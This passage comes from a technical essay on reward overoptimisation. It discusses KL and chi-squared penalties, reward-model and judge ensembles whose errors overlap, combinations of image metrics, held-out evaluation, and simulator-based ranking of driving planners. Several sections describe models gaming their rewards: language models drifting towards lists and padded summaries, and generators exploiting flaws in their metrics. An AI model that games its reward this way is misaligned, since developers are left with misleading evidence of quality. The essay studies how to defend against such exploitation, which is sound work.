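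In image generation, a penalty has done more than stopping training early would. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained a text-to-image model on rewards for placing the right objects in a picture and for rendering text correctly. The model made similar gains on these tasks with or without a well-chosen KL penalty, but picture quality on a separate set of prompts held up with the penalty and fell markedly without it. When the reward was PickScore, a learned score of human preference, dropping the penalty left measured quality intact but made the pictures' variety collapse. The paper suggests that quality held up because PickScore overlaps with the quality measures.

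The penalised solution helps explain this. The factor e^(r(x)/β) depends only on the reward, so two pictures with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Properties the reward doesn't measure therefore stay as they were unless changing them raises the reward. Stopping training early preserves these properties less well, because noisy updates can shift them. The language-model experiment could show less about this, since its proxy and its fixed judge both scored the overall quality of an answer.

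A penalty can even improve the main reward. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained an image model on four rewards at once and found that a penalty weight β of 0.001 reduced early exploitation of the three auxiliary rewards. The final score on the main task improved, and no individual reward ended lower. That value of β can't be carried over to another system, because β is measured in units of reward.

### When a tiny divergence buys a huge score

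Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that little has changed when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For such a reward, there are models with an arbitrarily high average reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

The construction makes extreme outputs slightly more common. Suppose that under the reference model the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, which gives an average reward of 1.5. For a chosen t above 10, a second model produces rewards above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

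| Threshold t | Reference model exceeds t | New model exceeds t | New average reward | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The average reward stays about eleven times as high while the divergence falls almost to zero. The last column gives another measure of the distance between the models, which behaves quite differently. If the extreme rewards are errors in the metric, unrelated to quality, the last model is no better than the reference model.

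This proves that such models exist but leaves open whether training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that divergence and reward would more likely grow together. A system that learns only from its own samples would hardly ever see an output with a probability of one in a billion. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about a fixed KL budget. Making an exploit more severe raises the reward without using any of that budget, while improving ordinary outputs does use it, so training under a budget may give up quality in ordinary outputs to make exploits more severe.

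They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models for language and found little sign of them. On text written by a chatbot, the larger model's rewards were close to a bell curve. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the chatbot was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would move the chatbot 13 nats from its starting point, while raising the average reward by about 0.02.

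Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* nevertheless reported that quality fell. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors aren't independent of quality and that the outputs a metric overrates most tend to be bad. This is true of the three-picture example, where a weak penalty filled the output with glitches even though the largest possible error is only 3.

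### What 0.01 nats guarantees

The RMM always lies between 0 and 1, so it can't produce enormous rewards. A simulator that starts at 0.78 can gain at most 0.22 on average. An exploit that worked in 1% of scenes could add at most about 0.01 to the overall score, even if every such scene went from 0 to 1. An exploit has to work in many scenes to raise the score much, and changing the model's behavior in many scenes increases its divergence from the starting model.

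Pinsker's inequality makes this exact. For any event A,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

The same limit applies to how far training can move the average of any score between 0 and 1. With a divergence of 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.07. If 5% of the reference simulator's rollouts contain a crash, at most about 12% of the trained simulator's rollouts can contain one. This holds for every kind of fault, including ones nobody thought to measure.

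The guarantee for the RMM is weaker because the metric scores 32 independent rollouts together. Their divergences add up to 0.32 nats, which raises the limit to 0.4.

A more serious uncertainty is whether the 0.01 target covers a complete rollout or a single movement. *RLFTSim* compares the models' "output distributions" without stating which. The divergence of a rollout is the sum of the average divergences at each movement, and an eight-second rollout has 16 half-second movements for each road user.

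| What the 0.01 nats covers | Divergence of the whole | Largest change in any probability |
|---|---|---|
| The complete rollout | 0.01 | 7 percentage points |
| Each movement, one road user | 0.16 | 28 points |
| Each movement, nine road users | 1.44 | 85 points |
| Each movement, 128 road users | 20.5 | No useful limit |

The 0.01 nats seems more likely to be an average per movement. Spread over a full scene with 128 road users, it would allow only about 0.000005 nats for each movement, which leaves very little room to learn. The results don't show which interpretation is right, because lowering the collision rate from 5.67% to 4.53% requires a divergence of at least 0.0013 nats for each road user, which is compatible with every row.

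Even on the strictest reading, the limit does little to constrain rare events. Within 0.01 nats, a fault that the reference simulator produces once in a million rollouts could become as common as one in 640. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in a fault's probability to seven percentage points, which is too loose for a fault such as driving into a pedestrian. The moving reference model does not help either, because the guarantee covers only the distance from that model's current version.

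### Penalising rare outputs more heavily

KL is lenient towards rare outputs because it counts the logarithm of how much more common they have become. The chi-squared divergence counts the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = E_P[P(x)/Q(x)] − 1

If training makes an output 10,000 times as common, that output adds 9.2 times its new probability to the KL divergence and 10,000 times its new probability to chi-squared. This is why chi-squared grew in the heavy-tailed example while KL vanished. A chi-squared limit of 0.01 would keep the one-in-a-million fault to at most about one in 10,000 outputs.

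Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a stronger reason to prefer it. They assume only that the metric and true quality have a correlation of ρ across the reference model's outputs. Their guarantee is

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [metric gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

with both gains measured in standard deviations under the reference model. The argument takes three steps.

1. On the reference model's outputs, the standardised metric equals ρ times standardised quality plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error. The error has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with quality.
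2. After training, the average error is the reference model's average of (P/Q − 1) times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed √χ².
3. Subtracting the largest possible error from the gain in the metric leaves gain that must be real.

Suppose the correlation between the metric and quality is 0.9, and training raises the metric by half a standard deviation at a chi-squared divergence of 1. The error can account for at most 0.44 of that, so quality must have risen by at least 0.07 of its own standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.5, the error could account for up to 0.87, more than the whole rise, so a gain in quality would not be guaranteed. The argument requires only finite variances, not light tails or independent errors.

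Laidlaw and colleagues tested their idea on tasks where they knew the true reward. In the first, a few automated cars control traffic flow. The true reward is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved quickly while everyone else waited. The second task is controlling a diabetic patient's insulin, with a proxy that gives too much weight to the cost of the insulin. In the third, a language model learns from a small reward model, and a larger one stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for the first two tasks.

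| Training | Traffic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

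Any penalty was much better than none in these tasks. Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one usually helped a little. For the language model, the difference was 0.13, which is less than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

In the insulin task, what the penalty compared mattered much more. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes the actions only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the patient reaches detects this change, while a penalty on single actions misses it. Traffic simulation carries a similar risk, because a slight bias in every half-second movement can put a car in another lane by the end of a rollout. Limiting the divergence of the complete rollout would also limit how much the situations reached can change, and would do so far more tightly than limiting the average divergence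 per movement.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) also favors chi-squared, based on a theory of language models trained on a fixed set of human comparisons. The KL divergence never exceeds chi-squared, so a limit on chi-squared also limits KL, but a limit on KL doesn't limit chi-squared. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains against the worst reward consistent with a given correlation. Its models had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, so the method suits a developer who cares more about avoiding disaster than about average performance.

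All these methods require the developer to choose how tightly to limit the model. The table from Laidlaw and colleagues shows each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer with only a proxy couldn't have identified. Their theory suggests setting the strength to the metric's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). To use this formula, the developer has to estimate ρ by scoring a sample of the reference model's outputs with human raters or a better measure than the metric.

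## Training on several metrics at once

A KL or chi-squared penalty limits how far a model can exploit a faulty metric, but it doesn't fix the metric. A developer can also make the reward harder to exploit by combining several metrics. If a picture scores well only because of a quirk in one metric, the others should score it badly, unless they share the quirk.

### Ways to combine scores

When several metrics score pictures on a common scale, the simplest way to combine them is to average their scores. A more cautious developer can use the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a multiple of how much the scores disagree, measured, for example, by their standard deviation.

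| Picture | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Fools one metric | 2 | 15, 2, 2 | 6.3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Fools all three | 2 | 9, 9, 8 | 8.7 | 8 | 8.2 |

The second picture ranks above the good one on the mean because one huge error outweighs two correct scores. It ranks last under both the minimum and the penalised mean. The third picture ranks first under every rule because all the metrics share the error that raises its scores. Those scores also agree more closely than the good picture's, so its penalty is smaller.

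Scoring by the minimum is cautious, but one mistaken metric can give a good output a low score. A picture with scores of 9, 9 and 2 does no better on the minimum than the picture that exploits a flaw in one metric, even if the 2 is the mistake.

Metrics on different scales need rescaling first. Before its training on Fréchet distances, the image generator pMF-B had a distance of 18.77 in the SigLIP2 feature space and 0.59 in the MAE space. In a plain sum, a 10% improvement in SigLIP2 would count 32 times as much as a 10% improvement in MAE. Yang and colleagues therefore use a normalised sum:

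L = Σ_i FD_i / (c_i + 0.01)

Here FD_i is the distance in space i, and c_i is its current value, which the program treats as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Every term stays close to 1, and training responds to percentage changes in the distances. The gradient is the same as that of Σ ln(FD_i + 0.01), so halving one distance roughly offsets doubling another. The normalised sum gives the metrics equal weight, but it doesn't provide the protection that the minimum does.

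### How much a shared error costs

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging helps when errors overlap. If J metrics have errors of equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

If the errors of J metrics have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging the metrics gives the same error variance as averaging J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Afrin and Shihab's test of four learned judges of text, this effective number was only about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. The true effective number for the four judges may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like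 errors shared by all four.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) gives a formula that converts the effective number of judges into accuracy. If each judge alone is right 84% of the time, four independent judges together would be right 98% of the time. Four judges with an effective number of 1.5 would be right 89% of the time, and an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be right 91% of the time.

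The scores alone are not enough to detect an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding some amount to an output's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Scores of 9, 9 and 8 could therefore belong to an excellent picture or to a bad one that every judge overrates. A penalty for disagreement affects only the errors that differ between judges, and averaging already reduces those.

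### Ensembles of reward models

Most experiments with combined rewards use language models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and a group of reward models is called an ensemble.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) treated the score from a large fixed reward model as the true quality, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had done. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different random seed. In one version they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters.

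When a program picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, using an ensemble improved the final quality by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or 75% with the flipped labels. With flipped labels, using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation with either of those two rules also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, it required a weight of 0.2, which lowered quality considerably.

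Randomly flipped labels probably harm an ensemble less than real human mistakes do. If raters tend to prefer long answers, for example, every reward model can learn the same preference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human comparisons and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models (trained them from scratch on general text), each with a different random seed, and made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members didn't.

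Ensemble members with different pretraining did make more varied errors. At the largest size, two such reward models chose the same summary out of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two that shared their pretraining. A still larger reward model then compared summaries picked as the best of 64 with ordinary output. It preferred the picked summaries 85.3% of the time when a single reward model had chosen them, 87.3% when an ensemble with shared pretraining had, and 90.0% when an ensemble with different pretraining had. Taking the minimum of the members' scores did slightly worse than taking the mean, at 88.3%.

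In reinforcement learning, ensembles reduced but did not eliminate the damage from a weak KL penalty. This was clearest for a chat assistant trained with the smallest reward models. The scores again come from the larger reward model, and the ensembles use the mean of their members' outputs.

| Reward | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 0.04 |
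| Five, different pretraining | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. Roughly half of the assistant's answers became lists, though only 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source. But when the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training leads to outputs very different from any in the comparisons, and that all the reward models extrapolate to these outputs in the same mistaken way.

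### Newer results and weight averaging

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this limit for reward models drawn independently from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. As the ensemble grows, the true quality of a model trained on the ensemble's mean reward approaches that of a model trained on the distribution's average reward. The gap shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of members. If the average reward is correct, training on a large ensemble therefore works about as well as training on the true reward, but if the average is biased, adding members only reproduces the bias more closely.

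Networks from different developers can still make the same errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the verdicts of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, on answers to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used only the mean, so it doesn't show whether a more cautious way of combining the verdicts would have delayed the fall.

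In Afrin and Shihab's own comparison, it made little difference whether the judges' scores were combined by mean or by minimum. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The answer with the highest mean score was correct for 12 problems, and the answer with the highest minimum score was correct for 13. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the test could have missed a moderate difference.

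Running many reward models takes a lot of computing power, so several groups have merged them. Weight-averaged reward models (WARM) start from one network, fine-tune several copies with different settings and average their parameters into one model. The copies need a common starting point, so they have only the weaker kind of variety in Eisenstein's comparison. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM on a bias that the reward models shared. Reinforcement learning still amplified the bias, and did so faster than with two other kinds of reward model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computing power by putting three small output layers on one shared network. This matched an ensemble of three full reward models, but outputs that rely on the same network are likely to share errors.

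*Rewarded soups* (2023) trains a separate copy of the generator on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters. The averaged generator sometimes beat one trained on the weighted sum of the rewards, possibly because averaging parameters reduces noise.

A weak reward model can make an ensemble worse even if it adds variety. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) used an ensemble to train models that fill in missing parts of pictures, and dropping a weak reward model improved the results.

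### Three feature spaces for images

Yang and colleagues applied the normalised sum to pMF-B. FDr6 includes the spaces they trained on, so the table also gives the ratios for the three spaces that were not used in training for any row.

| Trained on | FID | ConvNeXt-v2 | DINOv2 | CLIP | Average of these three | FDr6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 3.31 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 23.30 | 11.79 | 13.70 |
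| Inception | 0.81 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 21.07 | 9.95 | 10.81 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 10.84 | 5.93 | 5.85 |
| SigLIP2 and Inception | 0.89 | 0.95 | 4.99 | 13.75 | 6.56 | 5.95 |
| SigLIP2, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 9.81 | 5.10 | 4.20 |

Training on all three spaces lowered FDr6 by 69% and the average over the untrained spaces by 57%. FDr6 therefore overstates the gain, but most of the gain also appears in the untrained spaces. Training on Inception alone lowered the untrained average by only 16%.

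Much of this improvement comes from SigLIP2, which by itself lowered the untrained average by 50%. But training on SigLIP2 alone also more than doubled FID and worsened the ConvNeXt-v2 ratio. Adding Inception reversed both changes, though it made the DINOv2 and CLIP results somewhat worse. Adding MAE then more than made up for the loss in CLIP.

The fall in DINOv2 from 10.13 to 4.65 is better evidence that the pictures improved than the larger fall in CLIP from 23.30 to 9.81, because CLIP is closely related to SigLIP2, while DINOv2 was trained without any text.

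The combination made an even larger difference to the JiT generators. JiT-B had an FDr6 of 5.53 after training on the combination, against 22.48 after training on Inception alone. The larger JiT-L had an MAE ratio of 27.68 after training on SigLIP2 alone, compared with 8.07 for the original 50-step generator. Adding MAE to the training brought that ratio down to 0.96. The average ratio in the three spaces not used for training also fell, from 7.11 to 5.67, so the benefit went beyond the MAE score. These results are close to what we would expect from the argument for combining metrics, though part of the high MAE ratio after training on SigLIP2 alone may be left over from the conversion to a single step.

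### Whether the traffic score is already an ensemble

The RMM is a weighted sum of ten terms, but they don't work as an ensemble. Averaging cancels errors when several metrics estimate the same thing. The RMM's terms measure different parts of realism, so an accurate speed score can't correct a wrong collision score. The terms also share known faults, such as depending on automatically drawn boxes and failing to register timing.

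The terms provide some protection against crude exploits. A simulator that stopped every car to avoid collisions would lose points for speed and acceleration. But a gain on one term can still offset a loss on another. Collisions have five times the weight of linear speed, so raising the collision likelihood by 0.04 adds 0.01 to the score, which offsets a drop of 0.20 in the speed likelihood. That drop would be severe, since an exact copy of the recordings got only 0.561 for speed in 2023.

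There is little sign so far that training improves some groups of features at the expense of others. All three groups improved in *RLFTSim*, and none scored lower with SMART-R1 than with CAT-K in the comparison by Pei and colleagues. A group's average could still rise or stay level while one of its terms got worse.

Replacing the sum of the terms with their minimum would not work, because the terms have different maximum values. The exact copy got 0.330 for linear acceleration and 1.000 for collisions, so the minimum would usually be the acceleration term, and reducing collisions would then not raise the score. A better rule would penalise any term that fell below its value before training.

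Changing the weights of the metrics in the reward can also have unexpected effects. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of workflows. When correct syntax made up 60% of the reward, one language model's syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward without that emphasis. It had settled on a narrow range of outputs that mostly broke the rules. Another language model responded to the weights at least partly as intended.

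The effective weights in training may also differ from the stated ones. Some methods divide each reward by its standard deviation within a group of outputs before adding the rewards. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this divides each reward's weight by that reward's standard deviation. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and length has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their effective weights are 4 and 20, so trivial differences in length dominate training. The normalised sum for images also changes the effective weights, since a space counts for more as its distance shrinks.

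Another problem with fixed weights is that a reward keeps its weight after it reaches its maximum, when it gives no further signal. *JudgePanel* (2026) addresses this by raising the weights of rewards that are below a target and lowering the others. This keeps training focused on weak areas, but a developer still has to choose the targets, and a flawed metric that stays below its target would gain influence.

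### Fewer metrics left for testing

A metric used in the reward is no longer an independent test of the result. If a generator trains on Inception, SigLIP2 and MAE, half of FDr6 measures how well it did at the training task. This can change a ranking. JiT-H, trained on those three spaces, has an FDr6 of 2.65, better than the 3.26 of RAE-XL, a strong generator that did not train on these distances. But on the three spaces left out of training, RAE-XL averages 3.92 against 4.44 for JiT-H, a lead due entirely to CLIP. pMF-H, the best of Yang's generators, beats both on either measure, with an FDr6 of 1.89 and an average of 2.69 on the left-out spaces.

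Adding CLIP, DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-v2 to the loss would probably lower FDr6 further, but FDr6 would then offer no independent check of quality. Yang and colleagues ran a study with human voters partly to find out whether they had "merely found a broader but still hackable automatic metric".

A developer can reduce this drawback by setting some metrics aside before training begins. These should differ in kind from the training metrics, so DINOv2 is a better choice than CLIP when SigLIP2 is in the reward. They also must not be used for model selection. Yang and colleagues chose the three-space combination as their default after comparing several options on FDr6, so even the untrained spaces influenced the choice somewhat. With so few options, this can't have inflated the scores much, but none of the six spaces is strictly a held-out metric.

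## Testing the trained model with measures it was not trained on

Some independent evidence that a model has improved takes almost no effort to collect, but much of it is convincing only if the developer decides what to measure before seeing any results.

### Seven checks, from cheap to expensive

1. Before training, write down which measures will decide the matter and how large a change would count. A developer who tracks ten unrelated measures of an unchanged model has an 82% chance of seeing at least one improve by more than its standard error, and can then report that one.
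2. Score the reference model and the trained model with the same program, test cases and sampling settings. Reusing old scores is risky. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, the untrained SiT image generator has an FID of 8.30 in the main results and 8.86 in the list of checkpoints. That discrepancy is more than a fifth of the reported gain.
3. Plot the held-out measures against the training metric at every saved checkpoint. A single final score can't show whether the model was still improving or had peaked long before.
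4. Give a copy of the reference model the same amount of computing time without the metric. Otherwise the metric gets the credit for whatever extra training would have achieved anyway.
5. Look at the outputs whose scores rose most, because an exploit is most likely to show up there. Some of them were merely lucky, so score them again with new random draws first.
6. Ask people to compare outputs from the two models without telling them which is which. They may notice faults that nobody has written a metric for.
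7. Test the model in the job it is meant to do. Simulated traffic can look convincing and still lead engineers to choose the wrong driving software.

### Why a private test set is not enough

A private test set contains unseen data, but it may still be scored with the metric used in training. Waymo's secret test scenes guard against memorisation, but they are scored with the same RMM that supplied the reward. Flawed behaviour that raises the RMM on the training scenes will probably raise it on the test scenes too, just as the loud click inflates PESQ scores on recordings that no network has trained on.

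A held-out metric can expose a model that has learned to raise its training score without improving quality. But if a developer uses that metric to choose a checkpoint, it no longer gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint. If ten checkpoints are equally good and the metric measures each with independent, normally distributed error, the highest-scoring one will look, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations of that error better than it is.

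Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh outputs removes that luck but not the metric's systematic errors. If the metric overrates smooth textures, the developer may have picked the checkpoint with the smoothest textures, and that checkpoint will score high again. The final comparison therefore needs a measure that wasn't used to choose the checkpoint. For the same reason, if developers use the second predictor for molecules to decide when to stop training, they can't also use it as the final test.

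### How independent is another metric?

*Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* trained SiT on FID, then scored it on several other metrics. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) fell from 0.0043 to 0.0020, and the Fréchet distance in DINOv2's feature space fell from 230.39 to 164.88. The paper says all the metrics improved, but recall fell slightly.

KID is much less independent of FID than its different formula suggests. It belongs to a family of measures called maximum mean discrepancy, which compare how similar images are within each set and between the two sets:

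MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are features of real images, y and y′ are features of generated ones, and the kernel k measures how similar two images are. KID uses the same Inception features as FID, and its usual kernel is a cubic polynomial. Expanding the cube turns KID into a weighted sum of squared differences between the two sets' first, second and third moments. Training on FID already pushes the generator to match the mean and covariance, which determine the first two moments. A large fall in KID is therefore close to what one would expect from any successful training on FID.

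The DINOv2 distance is better evidence because it comes from a different network, though it still uses the Fréchet formula. It can also miss damage. In the outdated-queue run by Yang and colleagues, it improved by 6% while three other distances got much worse. SiT's 28% improvement is much larger, so the gain is probably real, but testing with one more network would have made the case considerably stronger.

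The paper also gives enough numbers for a rough version of the plot in the third check.

| Version of SiT | FID | DINOv2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.30 | 230.39 |
| Fine-tuned on its best images | 6.98 | 183.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.77 | 164.88 |

FID falls by 16% or 17% from each row to the next. The DINOv2 distance falls by 20% from the first row to the second, but by only 10% from the second to the third. The last two rows come from different training methods, so the table does not show a learning curve. The same pattern across checkpoints from a single run would suggest that each further reduction in FID was bringing less real improvement.

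Mild guidance might have produced part of the gain without any training. Precision rose by about as much as recall fell, and guidance also trades variety for fidelity. Yang and colleagues measured a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.60 for SiT with guidance, compared with 0.70 and 0.75 for the original SiT without guidance, though the two papers may not calculate these measures in quite the same way. The original SiT with mild guidance would be a useful extra baseline.

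Before relying on the held-out metric, a developer can also test it on outputs damaged on purpose, for example with the noise pattern that lowers FID when added to every picture. If the noise also improves the score on the held-out metric, that metric can't protect against the exploit.

### Asking people

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 valid votes from 17 people. Each voter saw two grids of nine images from the same category, without model names, and chose the one with higher visual fidelity or declared a tie. The left–right order was random. In comparisons between a trained generator and its original version, both grids started from the same random noise, which reduced the effect of chance. A tie counted as half a vote for each side.

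Voters preferred the trained version in all three families of generators. They still preferred real photographs to every generator in the study, including pMF-H, which came closest. That generator scores better than real photographs on FID and worse on FDr6, so the voters' preference here matched the FDr6 ranking.

All the trained generators in the study used a combination of SigLIP2, Inception and MAE features. The votes are therefore good evidence for training on that combination, but they don't show whether people would like the result of training on FID alone. That question is more interesting for JiT, where FID and FDr6 moved in opposite directions. Including the FID-only versions in the same vote would have answered it.

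There are enough votes to detect large differences. If they were spread evenly over the six comparisons in the study, each would have about 490, and the standard error of a preference share would be 2.3 percentage points. But the votes came from only 17 people, so they are not all independent. If individual voters' true preferences differed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would be closer to 3.3, and a result of 53% to 47% would be weak evidence of a preference.

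The voters also judged only fidelity. Nine images side by side can reveal repetition, but the voters weren't asked about it. Every generator used the sampling settings that gave its best FID, which may not be the ones that make its pictures most attractive. The margin could have been narrower if each developer had chosen the settings for human viewers.

### Ranking driving software

The main purpose of simulated traffic is to show which version of a car's driving software is better. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simulator could do this. They built 64 planners, programs that decide where the car should go next. At each moment, a planner considers 9 to 81 manoeuvres, looks 6 to 16 steps ahead, and begins the manoeuvre with the best predicted outcome.

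Each of the 64 planners drove through Waymo's test scenes while the simulator controlled the other road users. A planner lost points for collisions, leaving the road and straying from its route, and gained a few for progress. The aim was to find out whether the average scores ranked the planners correctly.

Peng and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Swapping the middle two of four planners gives 0.8. They tested a small simulator with one million parameters and a large one with ten million, before and after reinforcement learning. The reward penalised collisions and distance from the recorded path, so the simulators were not trained on the RMM.

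| Simulator | RMM (2023 version) | Rank correlation | Error in planner scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, before | 0.490 | 0.859 | 10.5 |
| Small, after | 0.597 | 0.865 | 10.1 |
| Large, before | 0.549 | 0.845 | 10.0 |
| Large, after | 0.608 | 0.866 | 9.5 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the trained simulators evaluate planners more accurately. Both rows improve, but the changes in rank correlation are small. If the 64 planners are treated as a random sample of possible planners, a standard formula for comparing two correlations that share a variable gives each difference a standard error of about 0.02, and neither improvement is clearly larger than that. The small simulator also gained much more in RMM than the other but much less in rank correlation, so RMM is a poor guide here to how much more useful a simulator became.

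The planner ranking treated as correct is also a problem. Nobody had driven the 64 planners on real roads, so Peng and colleagues took the planners' scores in replayed traffic as the truth, even though replayed cars can't react. The reward also pulled simulated cars towards their recorded paths, which alone could bring the results closer to replay. The four simulators' rankings agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96) much more than with the replay ranking, so either replay gives a misleading order or the simulators share an error.

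Replayed traffic can give misleading collision rates. *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving software, ran four planners in replayed traffic and in traffic that reacts. In replay, 39% to 47% of drives ended in a collision, mostly because a recorded car drove into a planner's car that had left its original path. Reactive traffic cut such collisions from 195 to 9 in 656 matched drives. The number of collisions that were the planner's fault didn't change significantly. The four planners ranked in the same order in both kinds of traffic, although the gaps between adjacent planners were too small to be sure of.

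Even so, reactive traffic isn't necessarily a better standard. *AETHER* also replaced its traffic with a few cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. The outcome changed in about half of the drives and the planners' scores rose, though the new traffic was also lighter. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced rule-following cars with learned ones in a planning benchmark, partly because the rule-following cars react late in complex traffic. Neither comparison shows which traffic is closest to real roads, and *AETHER* notes that nobody has tested its traffic against real driving.

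Robotics researchers have come closer to a proper test because they can run physical robots. *RoboWorld* (2026) ran eight robot control programs inside a learned video simulator and compared the results with a leaderboard from physical robots. The rank correlation between the two was 0.970, and it rose with the number of trials.

A high rank correlation can still hide a costly mistake. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two learned simulators on eight robot programs, using an established physics simulator as the truth. One put all eight in the right order. The other had a respectable rank correlation of 0.90 but underrated the three strongest programs:

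| Success rate in the reference simulator | Success rate in the weaker learned simulator |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

An engineer who relied on the simulator to choose among these three programs would have ranked the best one last. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a measure, the mean maximum rank violation, that accounts for the size of such errors. For each program, it takes the largest true difference between that program and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across the programs. Here the differences are 6, 3 and 6 points, so the average is 5.

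Engineers also need to know why a program fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that the best simulator's success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference. For the same simulator, the correlation was only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. Agreement also depends on which programs the test includes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, warns that a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a program that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

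None of these tests compares a traffic simulator before and after training on the RMM. Doing so would require only a set of planners and a better standard than replay, such as the planners' records on real roads.

### A gain of 0.004 on the RMM

Suppose a developer trains a traffic simulator on the RMM, and the simulator's score on the private test set rises from 0.782 to 0.786, about as much as RLFTSim's did. That rise is far too large to be due to chance in which scenes were tested, but ordinary extra training or a behavior that the metric wrongly rewards could explain it.

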